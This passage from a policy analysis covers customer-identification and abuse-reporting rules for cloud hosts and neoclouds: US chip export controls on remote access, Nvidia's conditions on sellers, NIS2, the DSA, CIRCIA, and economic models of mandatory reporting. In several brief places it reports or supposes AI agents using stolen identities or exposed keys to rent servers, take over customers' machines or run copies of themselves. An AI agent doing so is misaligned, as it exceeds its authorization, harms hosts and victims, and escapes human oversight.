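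The competitive worry is reasonable. The rule would have put American hosts on an equal footing with one another, but a foreign customer could still choose a foreign host that didn't ask for identification. Some commenters in 2021 made a similar point about the power to restrict customers, which they expected to push foreign buyers to companies based abroad.

If the rule drives an attacker from an American host to a European one, the attacker can still reach an American hospital, and American investigators may find it harder to get the records. The rule's benefit depends on how many attackers give up or make mistakes when they have to move. The department said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, which is a serious weakness in a proposal that could cost $172 million a year, though that figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country sells cloud services.

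In response to early complaints about cost, the department let companies design their own checks, dropped national identity numbers and added the exemption. These changes helped companies with unusual products more than they helped very small ones, which would still have to read the rule, write a programme and certify it every year.

### The Cato Institute's objections

In 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a broader argument against KYC rules for AI. It focuses on AI developers and doesn't discuss the 2024 proposal, but several of its points apply to hosts.

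Cato doubts that collecting information leads to enforcement, and its main example is American banking rules. It says that in a single year those rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 IRS investigations. Cato expects AI companies that face penalties to report every borderline case, as banks do.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks because it leaves out investigations by other agencies and criminals whom the checks deterred from using banks. The 2024 proposal also had no equivalent of the banks' automatic reports on large cash payments, since most customer records would have stayed with the provider. However, the department asked whether it should require providers to report warning signs of misuse to the government. If it had added that duty, Cato's prediction could well have come true, and small hosts would have had more reports to write.

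Cato also argues that dishonest customers will get around the checks. People avoid the banks' $10,000 reporting threshold by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones, and AI users could divide their work among several accounts or companies. Cato concludes that such rules show which customers are candid more than which are criminals. This is a strong objection to checks that each company carries out alone, but it also supports sharing, because companies that compare records can recognise a customer who has divided work among them.

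The privacy objection is harder to answer. Cato warns that detailed customer records would attract thieves and discourage security researchers from asking legitimate questions. Its example, a log of what people ask an AI model, is more revealing than a host's list of names and addresses, and hosts already hold card details and login records. But the rule would have added verified identities at hundreds of small companies, some of which probably protect their data poorly. A careless host could endanger a dissident who rents a server from it.

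CDT raised a narrower legal objection. It argued that the reports on AI training would force providers to give the government customer details that the Stored Communications Act lets them disclose only after a subpoena or similar order. It asked the department to drop those reports, limit them to companies the act does not cover, or explain how they were lawful. The objection does not apply to checks whose results stay with the provider.

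Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and more support for security. These might reduce abuse, but a penalty deters an attacker only if someone can identify them. Cato also warns that understaffed regulators may avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue start-ups, which would add to large companies' existing advantage. The department's cost estimates support part of this argument, because several of the costs are the same for a company of any size.

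### Identifying customers and sharing information

The proposal would have produced a great deal of information, but very little of it would have reached another host.

| Part of the proposal | Who receives the information | What another host learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The customer's own provider | Nothing |
| Yearly certification | The Department of Commerce | Nothing |
| Reports on AI training | The Department of Commerce | Nothing |
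| Orders against foreign persons or countries | All American providers | Whom to restrict, after months |
| Consortium, as a route to exemption | Its members | Whatever the members agree to share |

The proposed rule would have required providers to keep outsiders from accessing customers' identity records, but providers would not have had to apply this restriction when sharing threat information with other American providers or relevant consortia. Hosts that wanted to warn others would have had one less reason to worry, but no host would have been required to share.

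Suppose a host suspends 100 abusive customers in a year, and each of them applies to a second American host. Fifty pass as Americans, 30 use stolen or borrowed foreign identities, and 20 are foreigners who give their real names. Even if both hosts follow the rule, the second may accept all 100, because verifying a customer's name doesn't reveal the earlier suspension. If the hosts share indicators, the second can recognise the 20 by name, and any others who reuse a card, a login address or a stolen identity.

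Without information sharing, the rule would mainly have stopped people who gave up when a host asked for proof of identity. There may be many of them, since a stolen card is easier to get than one with matching documents. Police could also trace the 20 who used their real names, if the victims complained and the police asked for the records within two years.

Verified identities would still have made a sharing scheme more useful, because a customer can change cards in minutes but finding a new identity takes more effort. The proposal required neither a date of birth nor an identity number, so hosts would have had to check addresses too to avoid confusing people with common names. Even if standard records had halved the small host's $10,000 software bill, the host would have stayed out, because membership would have cost it $35,000 and returned only $15,000.

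AI agents make identity checks less reliable because the person named on an account may not be the one using it. An agent can rent a server with a stolen identity, or persuade or pay a person to open the account. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got in with customers' exposed keys, which would have worked even if those customers had passed every identity check.

The programme for deterring abuse is better suited to stolen keys. Its warning signs included unusual activity and signs that someone had taken over an account, and its suggested responses included changing the passwords or security codes. A host that noticed a stolen key this way could cancel it and warn other companies where the key might work, but the proposal did not require the host to warn them.

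## Customer checks imposed through the sale of AI chips

A regulator that places a duty on every host has to find the hosts that ignore it. A condition on the sale of AI chips avoids much of that search, because a neocloud has to buy its chips, and the seller can ask about the neocloud's customers before accepting the order. Few companies design such chips, and Nvidia is by far the largest. A condition on chip sales therefore reaches neoclouds that would never join a voluntary scheme.

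Losing access to chips would cost a neocloud far more than joining a scheme. The earlier neocloud has 1,000 GPUs and makes a yearly profit of $2 million. If it wanted to buy 500 more, expecting them to be as profitable, and the seller refused, it would give up $1 million a year, 25 times the $40,000 that membership cost the small host. It would accept expensive checks to avoid that. Finding out who owns each of its 200 customers, at four hours per customer and $65 an hour, would cost $52,000, and the new chips would still be well worth buying.

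The US government used this kind of pressure twice in 2026, both times to control which foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, could use advanced chips. Neither effort was aimed at the abuse of rented machines.

### The January 2026 condition

The first condition came with a relaxation of the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that controls exports, had normally refused licences to send advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let the bureau judge applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

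In return, the exporter must send the bureau a description of the know-your-customer (KYC) procedures used by the company receiving the chips. Those procedures have to keep out military users and others whom the export rules already bar. If the company rents out computing, the exporter must also list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The company may not share the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees.

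The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each. That estimate can cover little more than filling in the form, since no data centre could check its customers in 17 minutes. The condition applies only to chips bound for China and Macau, so it hardly affects small neoclouds elsewhere. But it made a seller accountable for how its buyer checks customers, and the second rule extended that idea to data centres in the rest of the world.

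### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. Tencent, for example, had a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts such rentals.

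Anyone who sends advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million points of "aggregate total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of the 22, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this includes Hong Kong. Under the export rules, a seller who is aware that something is highly probable "knows" it.

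The rule adds together linked data centres that share work, so a data centre can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from another country who trains models for a Chinese company, so using an intermediary doesn't avoid it either.

The duty continues after the sale. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to anyone who holds the chips, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing them. If the operator later starts serving covered companies above the limit, it needs a licence of its own. Data centres that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get one.

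The rule has two notable gaps. The limit doesn't count computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if someone files a report. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), the rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

A separate rule requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are, because the bureau thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from these countries. A seller doesn't need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the seller must then report its sales every month. A small Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese customers therefore has to wait for a licence that an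 American competitor in the same city doesn't need.

### What 12 million points means in chips

A chip's points are the number of operations it can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 points

The number of H100s that would use up the limit is:

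12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

So up to 757 of them stay within the limit. The bureau didn't convert the limit into a number of chips, but the National Law Review estimated the points for other common chips. The last column applies the Review's figures to a neocloud that owns 1,000 chips of a single type.

| Chip | Points per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Share of a 1,000-chip neocloud |
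|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 76% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 57% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 33% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 22% |

Points from different chips count toward the same limit. If covered companies can use 400 H100s and 160 B200s between them, the total is about 12.1 million points, slightly over the limit. Nvidia also sells its newest chips in racks of 72. Three racks of B300s come to about 11.7 million points, so a fourth would exceed the limit.

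Only a large customer would reach the limit alone. At $2.50 per GPU per hour, renting 758 H100s all year costs $16.6 million. But the limit applies to the combined total for all the covered companies that a data centre serves, so 95 small Chinese customers with one eight-GPU server each would exceed it.

The smallest neoclouds can't exceed the limit. One with 500 H100s has only 7.9 million points, even if every customer is Chinese. With 500 B200s it would have 18 million, so the limit will affect smaller companies as they replace old chips with faster ones. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million points a year without a licence, more than twice the limit.

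A small neocloud must also consider an older rule, from 2023, on chips exported "for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight quote the bureau's current view that this includes chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing. Because the test depends on the customer's share and not on the data centre's size, a neocloud that rents 60 of its 100 GPUs to one Chinese company could fail it while using less than a tenth of the 12 million points.

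### Missing information as a warning sign

The bureau expects a chip seller to obtain and keep information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether any customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies from the listed places. Another National Law Review (2026) article adds that the seller must warn the buyer that later serving such customers above the limit would require a licence.

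If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau treats this as a red flag and presumes the seller knows about a prohibited use, unless the seller clears up the doubt before going ahead.

Suppose a Dutch neocloud with 600 B200s orders 200 more. It has 300 customers, most of whom signed up online with an email address and a card, and it knows the owners of only 40. Perhaps none of the other 260 are Chinese, but the seller can't show that. The seller can ask the neocloud for better records, apply for a licence or drop the order.

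Poor records often protect a host in an abuse case because nobody can prove what it knew about a customer. But a neocloud buying AI chips has a strong reason to improve its records, because it can lose the hardware if they are poor.

The Dutch company might need to check only its largest customers. If the 40 it has identified are not Chinese and rent 550 of the 800 chips, the other 260 can use at most 250 chips, or 9 million points. That would keep the company within the limit even if all 260 were Chinese. But the bureau asks whether "any" customers have such owners, so a cautious seller may want to see checks on all of them.

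### What sellers ask for

Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese rentals before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told cloud partners worldwide to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. It gave these instructions verbally and applied them only to new deals. It also required Southeast Asian companies seeking to become official partners to install its tracking software.

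After the rule, some sellers went further. On November 26, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia's chips had told neoclouds they would not supply any GPUs if Chinese companies would rent any of the capacity. CNBC based this on two people familiar with the matter, and neither Nvidia nor the Department of Commerce immediately responded (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). CNBC's report doesn't establish how many sellers have adopted the condition.

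A seller might be stricter than the law because a complete ban is simpler to check than a total that changes whenever a customer rents another server. Suppose a seller would make $500,000 on an order from a neocloud with a few Chinese customers, but sees a 2 per cent chance that the neocloud will exceed the limit and cost the seller $30 million in penalties and lost business. The expected loss is $600,000, so the seller refuses the order, although the neocloud would very probably have stayed within the law.

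Nvidia now also requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can take the chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements, so it is unclear whether they apply to the smallest buyers or how Nvidia checks the lists.

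Export controls may be only part of the reason for the lists. A customer's capacity needs and a building's completion date help Nvidia judge whether anyone will use the chips, but reveal little about nationality. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has always closely watched how the company divides its chips among cloud customers, and that fears of a glut in 2027 make the task more important.

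Nvidia can also put pressure on neoclouds through their finances. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed up to $32 billion in possible purchasing commitments to neoclouds, which take effect only if a neocloud raises the money, installs the hardware and wins Nvidia's approval. A small company that needs such a commitment to get a loan can't easily refuse if Nvidia asks for its customer list.

### The dispute over the bureau's authority

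US export law covers goods, software and technology. A company that rents out computing time sends the customer none of these, and the bureau used to accept that its rules therefore didn't cover the service. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the rules. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that the Senate has not approved it.

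The November rule deals with this by regulating the hardware. When a data centre begins to use its chips for a restricted purpose, the bureau counts the change as a transfer within the country, even if the chips don't move. WilmerHale think it is unclear whether the law allows every part of this, and note that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the licences would exempt existing data centres from.

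The bureau has clearer legal authority over chips shipped abroad than over rentals, because a shipment is an ordinary export and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau require a licence for it. If a court rejected the bureau's control over rentals, sellers would probably still have to ask about a neocloud's customers before shipping. A neocloud that already had all the chips it needed would benefit most from such a ruling. Sellers could also keep their own conditions, because they don't need the bureau's authority to choose their customers.

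The bureau's reading of the 2023 rule is also open to dispute. The bureau maintains that the rule always covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it tells anyone who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that the restriction had always existed, since the bureau had appeared to tolerate such rentals. A neocloud that relied on the old advice may now fear that its records will incriminate it, which gives it a reason to keep them from outsiders, including other members of an abuse-sharing scheme.

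Officials seem to have disagreed about the rule too. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of a split within the government. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so it may still change the terms.

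### Nationality and abuse

The rule could help the sharing of abuse information by improving customer records. A neocloud that has to satisfy a chip seller will have records of its customers' names and owners, and someone whose job is to keep them up to date. This makes it easier to match a scheme's indicators against those records.

But the seller asks about ownership and nationality, which reveal little about how a customer behaves. The table gives some hypothetical cases.

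| Customer | Check for the chip seller | Check against an abuse-sharing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore branch of a Chinese retailer, training a chatbot | Counts towards the limit | No match, because it has done nothing wrong |
| Thief in Ohio with a stolen card | Passes if the stolen identity is American | Matches if another member has reported the card |
| French company that three hosts have suspended for fraud | Passes | Matches if it reuses a card or address |
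| Rogue AI agent using a German company's exposed key | Passes, because the account belongs to the German company | Matches if another member has reported the key |

Turning away Chinese-owned customers is a very inefficient way to reduce abuse. Suppose a neocloud has 200 customers, of which ten are Chinese-owned and two are abusive. If Chinese-owned customers are no more likely than others to be abusive, dropping all ten removes 0.1 abusive customers on average.

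Other neoclouds also receive no warning, because a neocloud gives the information only to the seller, which may have to show it to the bureau. Like the 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers, the rule therefore does little to stop displacement. It also creates some, because a Chinese company that one neocloud drops can apply to another, which has to investigate the company's ownership from scratch.

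Nvidia might be able to spot a customer who splits a large job among several neoclouds to stay under a limit, which the individual neoclouds would miss. If the same customer appeared on four neoclouds' lists, Nvidia could add up the capacity. But neoclouds submit the lists before they receive the chips, so the lists probably name large customers who have booked in advance. Someone who signs up online six months later with a stolen card won't be on any of them. Neoclouds will also be reluctant to let a supplier pass the lists on, since the lists identify their most valuable customers.

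### Who feels little pressure

Web hosts that rent out ordinary servers don't buy advanced chips, so the rule gives them no reason to change anything. A neocloud with old chips and no plans to expand doesn't need a seller's approval either. If it is outside the United States, it still has to obey the limit on covered companies, but it places no new orders that would prompt a request for its records. A neocloud can also avoid questions by buying second-hand. A sale of covered chips within a foreign country can still require a licence, but a small dealer is less likely than a large distributor to ask for proof, and the bureau is less likely to notice. GPU owners who rent out one or two machines through a marketplace may never deal with a large chip seller.

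Sellers also have less influence when chips are plentiful. Since the rule took effect, Stan reports, thousands of B300s have come up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and rents for the chip have fallen about 7 per cent in a month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. A neocloud that one seller turns away may now find another that needs the sale. Strict enforcement is also expensive for Nvidia. Faisal cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027.

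A seller could require neoclouds to join an abuse-sharing scheme before selling them chips. The company that wanted 500 more chips would pay $40,000 a year to protect $1 million in profit. But neither the November rule nor the reported conditions include such a requirement, and sellers have little reason to add it. A seller risks penalties if its chips serve Chinese companies above the limit, but it normally loses nothing when a neocloud's customer uses the chips to attack a hospital.

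## Legal duties to report abuse and exemptions for small firms

Chip sellers lose little when a neocloud's customers misuse its machines, so any duty to deal with abuse would have to come from the law. A law could require a host to identify its customers, report incidents to an authority, act on the notices it receives, or share indicators with other providers. Only sharing indicators would directly warn a second host about a customer the first has suspended, and neither the European Union nor the United States requires it.

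| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Hosts that sell domain names must know who holds each name | Proposed in 2024 for foreign cloud customers |
| Report incidents to an authority | Medium-sized and larger cloud and data centre companies, and some small hosts | Rule awaiting final approval, with most small companies exempt |
| Act on notices | Hosts of every size | Mainly copyright notices, in return for protection from lawsuits |
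| Share indicators | Voluntary | Voluntary, with legal protection until December 11, 2026 |

### NIS2

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, sets security and reporting duties that each member state writes into its own law. It covers cloud and data centre companies that are at least medium-sized. Under the EU's standard definition, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

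A web host with five employees normally falls below that threshold. The 1,000-GPU neocloud described earlier probably doesn't, even if it also has only five employees, because it earns $17.5 million a year and its chips alone are likely worth more than €10 million.

NIS2 covers some small hosts because it applies to companies of any size that provide domain name system (DNS) services, which translate a website's name into an internet address. The definition of these services includes running name servers for other people's domains, as many web hosts do for their customers. Read literally, it puts a five-person host that does this in the "essential" class, alongside the largest cloud companies. A host that only resells domain names has a narrower duty. It must keep each holder's name, email address and telephone number, have a procedure for verifying them, and answer justified requests for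 the data within 72 hours.

A covered company must report a significant incident to its national authority or incident response team. It sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours with any indicators of compromise it has, and normally a final report a month later. An incident is an event that compromises data or services. It is significant if it could cause the company serious disruption or financial loss, or cause others considerable damage.

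That definition fits a break-in much better than abuse by a customer. If an AI agent takes over a customer's server, the host may have to report it. But if someone rents a server in the normal way and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital has an incident, while the host's own systems have worked as intended.

NIS2 leaves information sharing between companies voluntary, but governments must ensure that companies can share, including some that the directive doesn't otherwise cover. Companies outside its scope can also report significant incidents voluntarily without taking on new obligations.

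The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would remove small DNS providers from NIS2, and with them many of the web hosts the directive now covers. It would also move "small mid-caps", companies just above medium size, from the "essential" class to the "important" class, which has lighter supervision. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reports a provisional deal on a separate package of laws that would define small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. If NIS2 adopted those limits, a neocloud with several thousand GPUs could qualify as a small mid-cap.

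*New EU Cybersecurity Package* (Karniyevich, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes for political agreement on the NIS2 changes by early 2027, after which member states would have a year to apply them. Small DNS providers will therefore probably stay covered until 2028. Another proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would let companies file incident reports under several EU laws through a single website. National governments agreed in October on their position on simpler reporting rules, according to *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026).

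### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires every hosting company that serves customers in the EU, whatever its size, to give people a way to report illegal content and to decide on their reports promptly and carefully. A host that removes something or suspends a customer must tell the customer why. It must also alert the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

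A host that ignores a well-founded notice can lose its protection from liability for what a customer stores, so it has a reason to act even if no regulator is monitoring it.

Small companies are exempt from publishing yearly reports on their decisions. Small online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, are also exempt from several other duties, including one to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. An ordinary web host usually isn't a platform, so the suspension duty wouldn't apply to it, whatever its size.

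The act works well for a phishing page, because the person who reports it can give its address and the host can check it. It is less useful against attack traffic or a rogue AI agent running on rented GPUs, where there may be no content to point to. The act also forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their customers store or send, so a host can comply by waiting for notices. It doesn't require the host to tell anyone else about a customer it has suspended.

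### CIRCIA

The US equivalent of NIS2's reporting duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule, companies in critical industries will have to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and that the review was still under way on November 11. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule to take effect.

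The final text is not public, so its scope could differ from the 2024 draft. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) explains that the draft covered any company larger than a small business in 16 industries, including information technology. It also covered some types of organization of any size, such as hospitals and communications providers. In 2024 the small-business limit for web hosting and computing infrastructure companies was $40 million in yearly revenue. The neocloud that earns $17.5 million would therefore normally be exempt in the United States, although it would have to report incidents in the EU.

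CISA estimated that the draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) describes complaints that the draft was too broad and clashed with dozens of other reporting rules. The final version may therefore be narrower.

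Like NIS2, CIRCIA mainly covers break-ins. Under the draft rule, an incident counts only if it endangers a company's systems or data "without lawful authority" and has substantial effects. CISA promises to use the reports to warn other possible victims quickly, so some indicators could reach other hosts through the government, though few would concern customers who rented a server and misused it.

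### Laube and Böhme's model of compulsory reporting

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, asked whether a legal duty to report security breaches leaves companies better off overall. In their model, a breach at one of two identical firms can spread to the other. An authority that receives reports can warn the firms, which makes breaches less likely to spread. But reporting creates paperwork and damages a firm's reputation, so firms prefer to stay silent unless the authority checks on them.

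The authority audits a firm with probability *a*. If it finds an unreported breach, the firm pays *q* anyway, plus a fine *S*. A firm that knows about a breach therefore expects to pay *q* if it reports and *a*(*q* + *S*) if it doesn't. It reports if:

*a* ≥ *q* / (*q* + *S*)

Without audits, no fine is large enough to make firms report. If reporting costs $20,000 and the fine is $100,000, the authority has to audit one firm in six. If reporting costs as much as the fine, it has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme point out that Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, so a law covering all of them would need 40,000 audits at that second rate.

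A larger fine reduces the number of audits needed to make hosts report, but a small host may be unable to pay it. If reporting cost each host $20,000 and the authority could collect only $50,000 from a host, it would have to audit almost 29 per cent of such hosts to make them report. An auditor also can't tell whether a firm concealed a breach or never noticed it, so the authority would fine both kinds of firm.

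The table applies the model's formulas to invented amounts. A breach costs a firm $100,000 directly, the fine is also $100,000, and firms notice 80 per cent of their breaches. The model's measure of how easily breaches spread is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and full information would let the authority reduce it by a fifth.

| For each firm | No duty | Duty, reporting costs $20,000 | Duty, reporting costs $2,000 |
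|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit | None | 17% | 2% |
| Security spending | $32,600 | $40,100 | $34,100 |
| Chance of a breach | 45% | 35% | 42% |
| Total expected cost | $77,300 | $82,600 | $76,700 |

A legal duty to report breaches prevents many of them when reporting is expensive, but it costs firms more than it saves them. If reporting is cheap, the duty prevents fewer breaches but leaves firms slightly better off. Laube and Böhme find that a duty is most likely to help when breaches spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms detect most breaches and the authority makes good use of the reports. They note that there is little evidence on how useful authorities' warnings are.

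The model leaves out harm to anyone except the firms. This matters a great deal for hosting because outsiders suffer most of the damage, so a duty could be worthwhile for the public even if it cost hosts money. The model also leaves out the government's audit costs, which would weigh against a duty.

### Looking less hard

In this model, firms can't change how many of their breaches they notice. In a later model, from Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, they can choose how much to spend on detection. In the paper's main example, firms with no duty to report spend about 15 per cent of their budget on detection and 1 per cent on prevention. With a duty and a small fine, they almost reverse those shares. Reporting makes each breach more expensive, so firms prevent more breaches and have fewer to detect. Larger fines raise spending on detection again.

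That shift does little harm in the model, because the authority audits every firm and no firm can save money by staying ignorant. But a regulator couldn't audit every small host, and a host can't prevent a customer's misuse just by updating its software, so it may find it cheaper not to look for misuse.

Suppose 100 abusive customers use a small host in a year, and a reasonable search finds 80 of them. Each one found saves the host $50 after the cost of searching, for a total gain of $4,000. A new law then requires the host to send other providers a full report on every abusive customer it finds. Each report takes an hour of staff time, which costs $65. The host now loses $15 on each customer it finds, so it saves money if it stops searching. Other providers then receive no reports, and the 80 customers the host would have suspended continue their abuse.

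If a regulator audited 2 per cent of hosts, it would have to fine them more than $750 for each abusive customer they had missed to make searching worthwhile for hosts again. But a host that searched honestly and still missed 20 customers would then owe more than $15,000 in any year it was audited.

Making reports cheaper avoids this problem. If software cut the cost of each report by three-quarters, to about $16, the host would still gain $34 from every discovery and would keep searching even without the threat of a fine.

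### Sending useless data

A host can also obey a sharing law by sending a lot of worthless information. It could forward the IP address behind every failed login attempt on its servers, which would cost almost nothing and look diligent to a regulator that counted reports. Laube and Böhme mention over-reporting as a problem seen under other notification laws, but leave it out of their models.

Whoever receives the data bears the cost of junk reports. In the earlier example, a scheme's indicators wrongly matched 2 per cent of a small host's 10,000 customers. If junk reports doubled that rate, the host would have 198 more false matches to investigate, which would take 66 hours and cost about $4,300 a year.

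A law could reduce junk reports by requiring evidence with each one, such as the time, the type of misuse and a log extract. Gathering evidence takes work, so requiring too much would again discourage hosts from looking for abuse. A law could instead have recipients mark the reports that helped them, with each host judged by the share of its reports marked helpful. A very small host might send too few reports to be scored fairly.

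A regulator could also use test customers, as a rating company could. The regulator would rent a server, run a harmless imitation of an attack, and check whether the host sent a usable report, so a host couldn't pass by sending useless ones.

### What a size exemption saves

Many compliance costs are fixed, so a legal duty costs small hosts far more per customer than large ones. For example, if a full duty to check, report and share cost every provider $30,000 a year plus $1 per customer, a host with 1,000 customers would pay $31 per customer, while one with 100,000 would pay $1.30.

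| Providers | Number | Customers each | Cost per customer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 1,000,000 | $1.03 | $10.3 million |
| Mid-sized | 100 | 50,000 | $1.60 | $8 million |
| Small | 1,000 | 1,000 | $31.00 | $31 million |

Exempting the small hosts removes 63 per cent of the total cost but leaves only 6 per cent of customers uncovered. It lowers the average cost per covered customer from $3.08 to $1.22. These savings explain why legislators like size limits. A single limit is also simple. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* cites legal certainty and an end to wide differences between member states as reasons for using one.

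But abusive customers can use a published limit to find exempt hosts. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is abusive at every provider, for a total of 16,000, and the duty lets covered providers find and suspend 80 per cent of theirs. With the exemption, they suspend 12,000. If half of those give up and the other half move to exempt hosts, the number of abusive customers at exempt hosts rises from 1,000 to 7,000. The total across all providers still falls by 6,000, at a cost of about $3,000 for each abusive customer removed.

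Covering the small hosts as well would cost $31 million. It would remove another 6,800 abusive customers, at about $4,600 each, if suspended customers then had nowhere left to go. The exemption therefore makes sense only if an abusive customer typically does less than $4,600 of harm. The harm may range from much less than that for a spammer to far more for someone who attacks a hospital.

A size limit can also discourage growth. A host just below the limit, with 1,000 customers, would have to pay $31,000 a year once it crossed the limit, so it might turn business away or split into two companies. Splitting is harder under rules that count companies with the same owner together, as the EU's definition of a small company generally does.

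### Other ways to draw the line

A limit based on rented computing would cover a neocloud with few staff and many chips but exempt ordinary web hosts. It could be measured in the chip rule's points. A limit of one million points, for example, would cover any company that rented out at least 64 H100s. Such a limit would suit the risk of AI agents renting GPUs to run copies of themselves. But like the threshold Egan and Heim proposed for identity checks, it would miss most abuse on ordinary servers, and customers could avoid it by splitting their work.

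A lighter duty could require every host to keep a working contact for abuse reports and check new customers against a shared list of suspended ones, but not to search for abuse or write reports. The Digital Services Act already follows this pattern, since every host must handle notices but small ones don't have to publish yearly reports. Suppose the lighter duty costs a small host $5,000 a year plus $1 per customer, and lets it turn away three-quarters of the 6,000 displaced customers, who then give up.

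The duty could also fall on the companies that rent servers to small hosts. If 20 upstream providers each serve 50 small hosts and spend $100,000 a year, plus $1 for each of the small hosts' customers, the total is $3 million. The last column compares the options, assuming that upstream checks work as well as the lighter duty.

| Rule for small hosts | Yearly cost | Further abusive customers removed | Cost for each |
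|---|---|---|---|
| Full duty | $31 million | 6,800 | $4,600 |
| Lighter duty | $6 million | 4,500 | $1,300 |
| Duty on upstream providers | $3 million | 4,500 | $700 |

The upstream duty reaches only hosts that rent their machines, though it seems the cheapest option. A small host that owns its servers still buys a network connection, but the network company sees only traffic and doesn't know who signed up. If many small hosts own their servers, displaced customers can move to those hosts. An upstream provider that faces a large fine may also cut off a small host because of one bad customer, which would hurt hundreds of innocent customers.

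The lighter duty has fewer gaps and doesn't require a small host to show its customer records to a supplier that may also be a competitor. But it depends on larger providers to supply the list, so it would work best alongside a full duty for them.

### Moving to other countries

A cloud company that moves its office out of the EU is still subject to NIS2 if it is large enough to be covered and continues to offer its services in the EU. It must then appoint a representative in a member state. If it doesn't, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it, though a fine may be hard to collect from a small company on another continent.

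Companies can also choose which EU country supervises them. A cloud provider normally answers to the member state where it makes its main decisions about security, so a country with few inspectors could attract careless providers.

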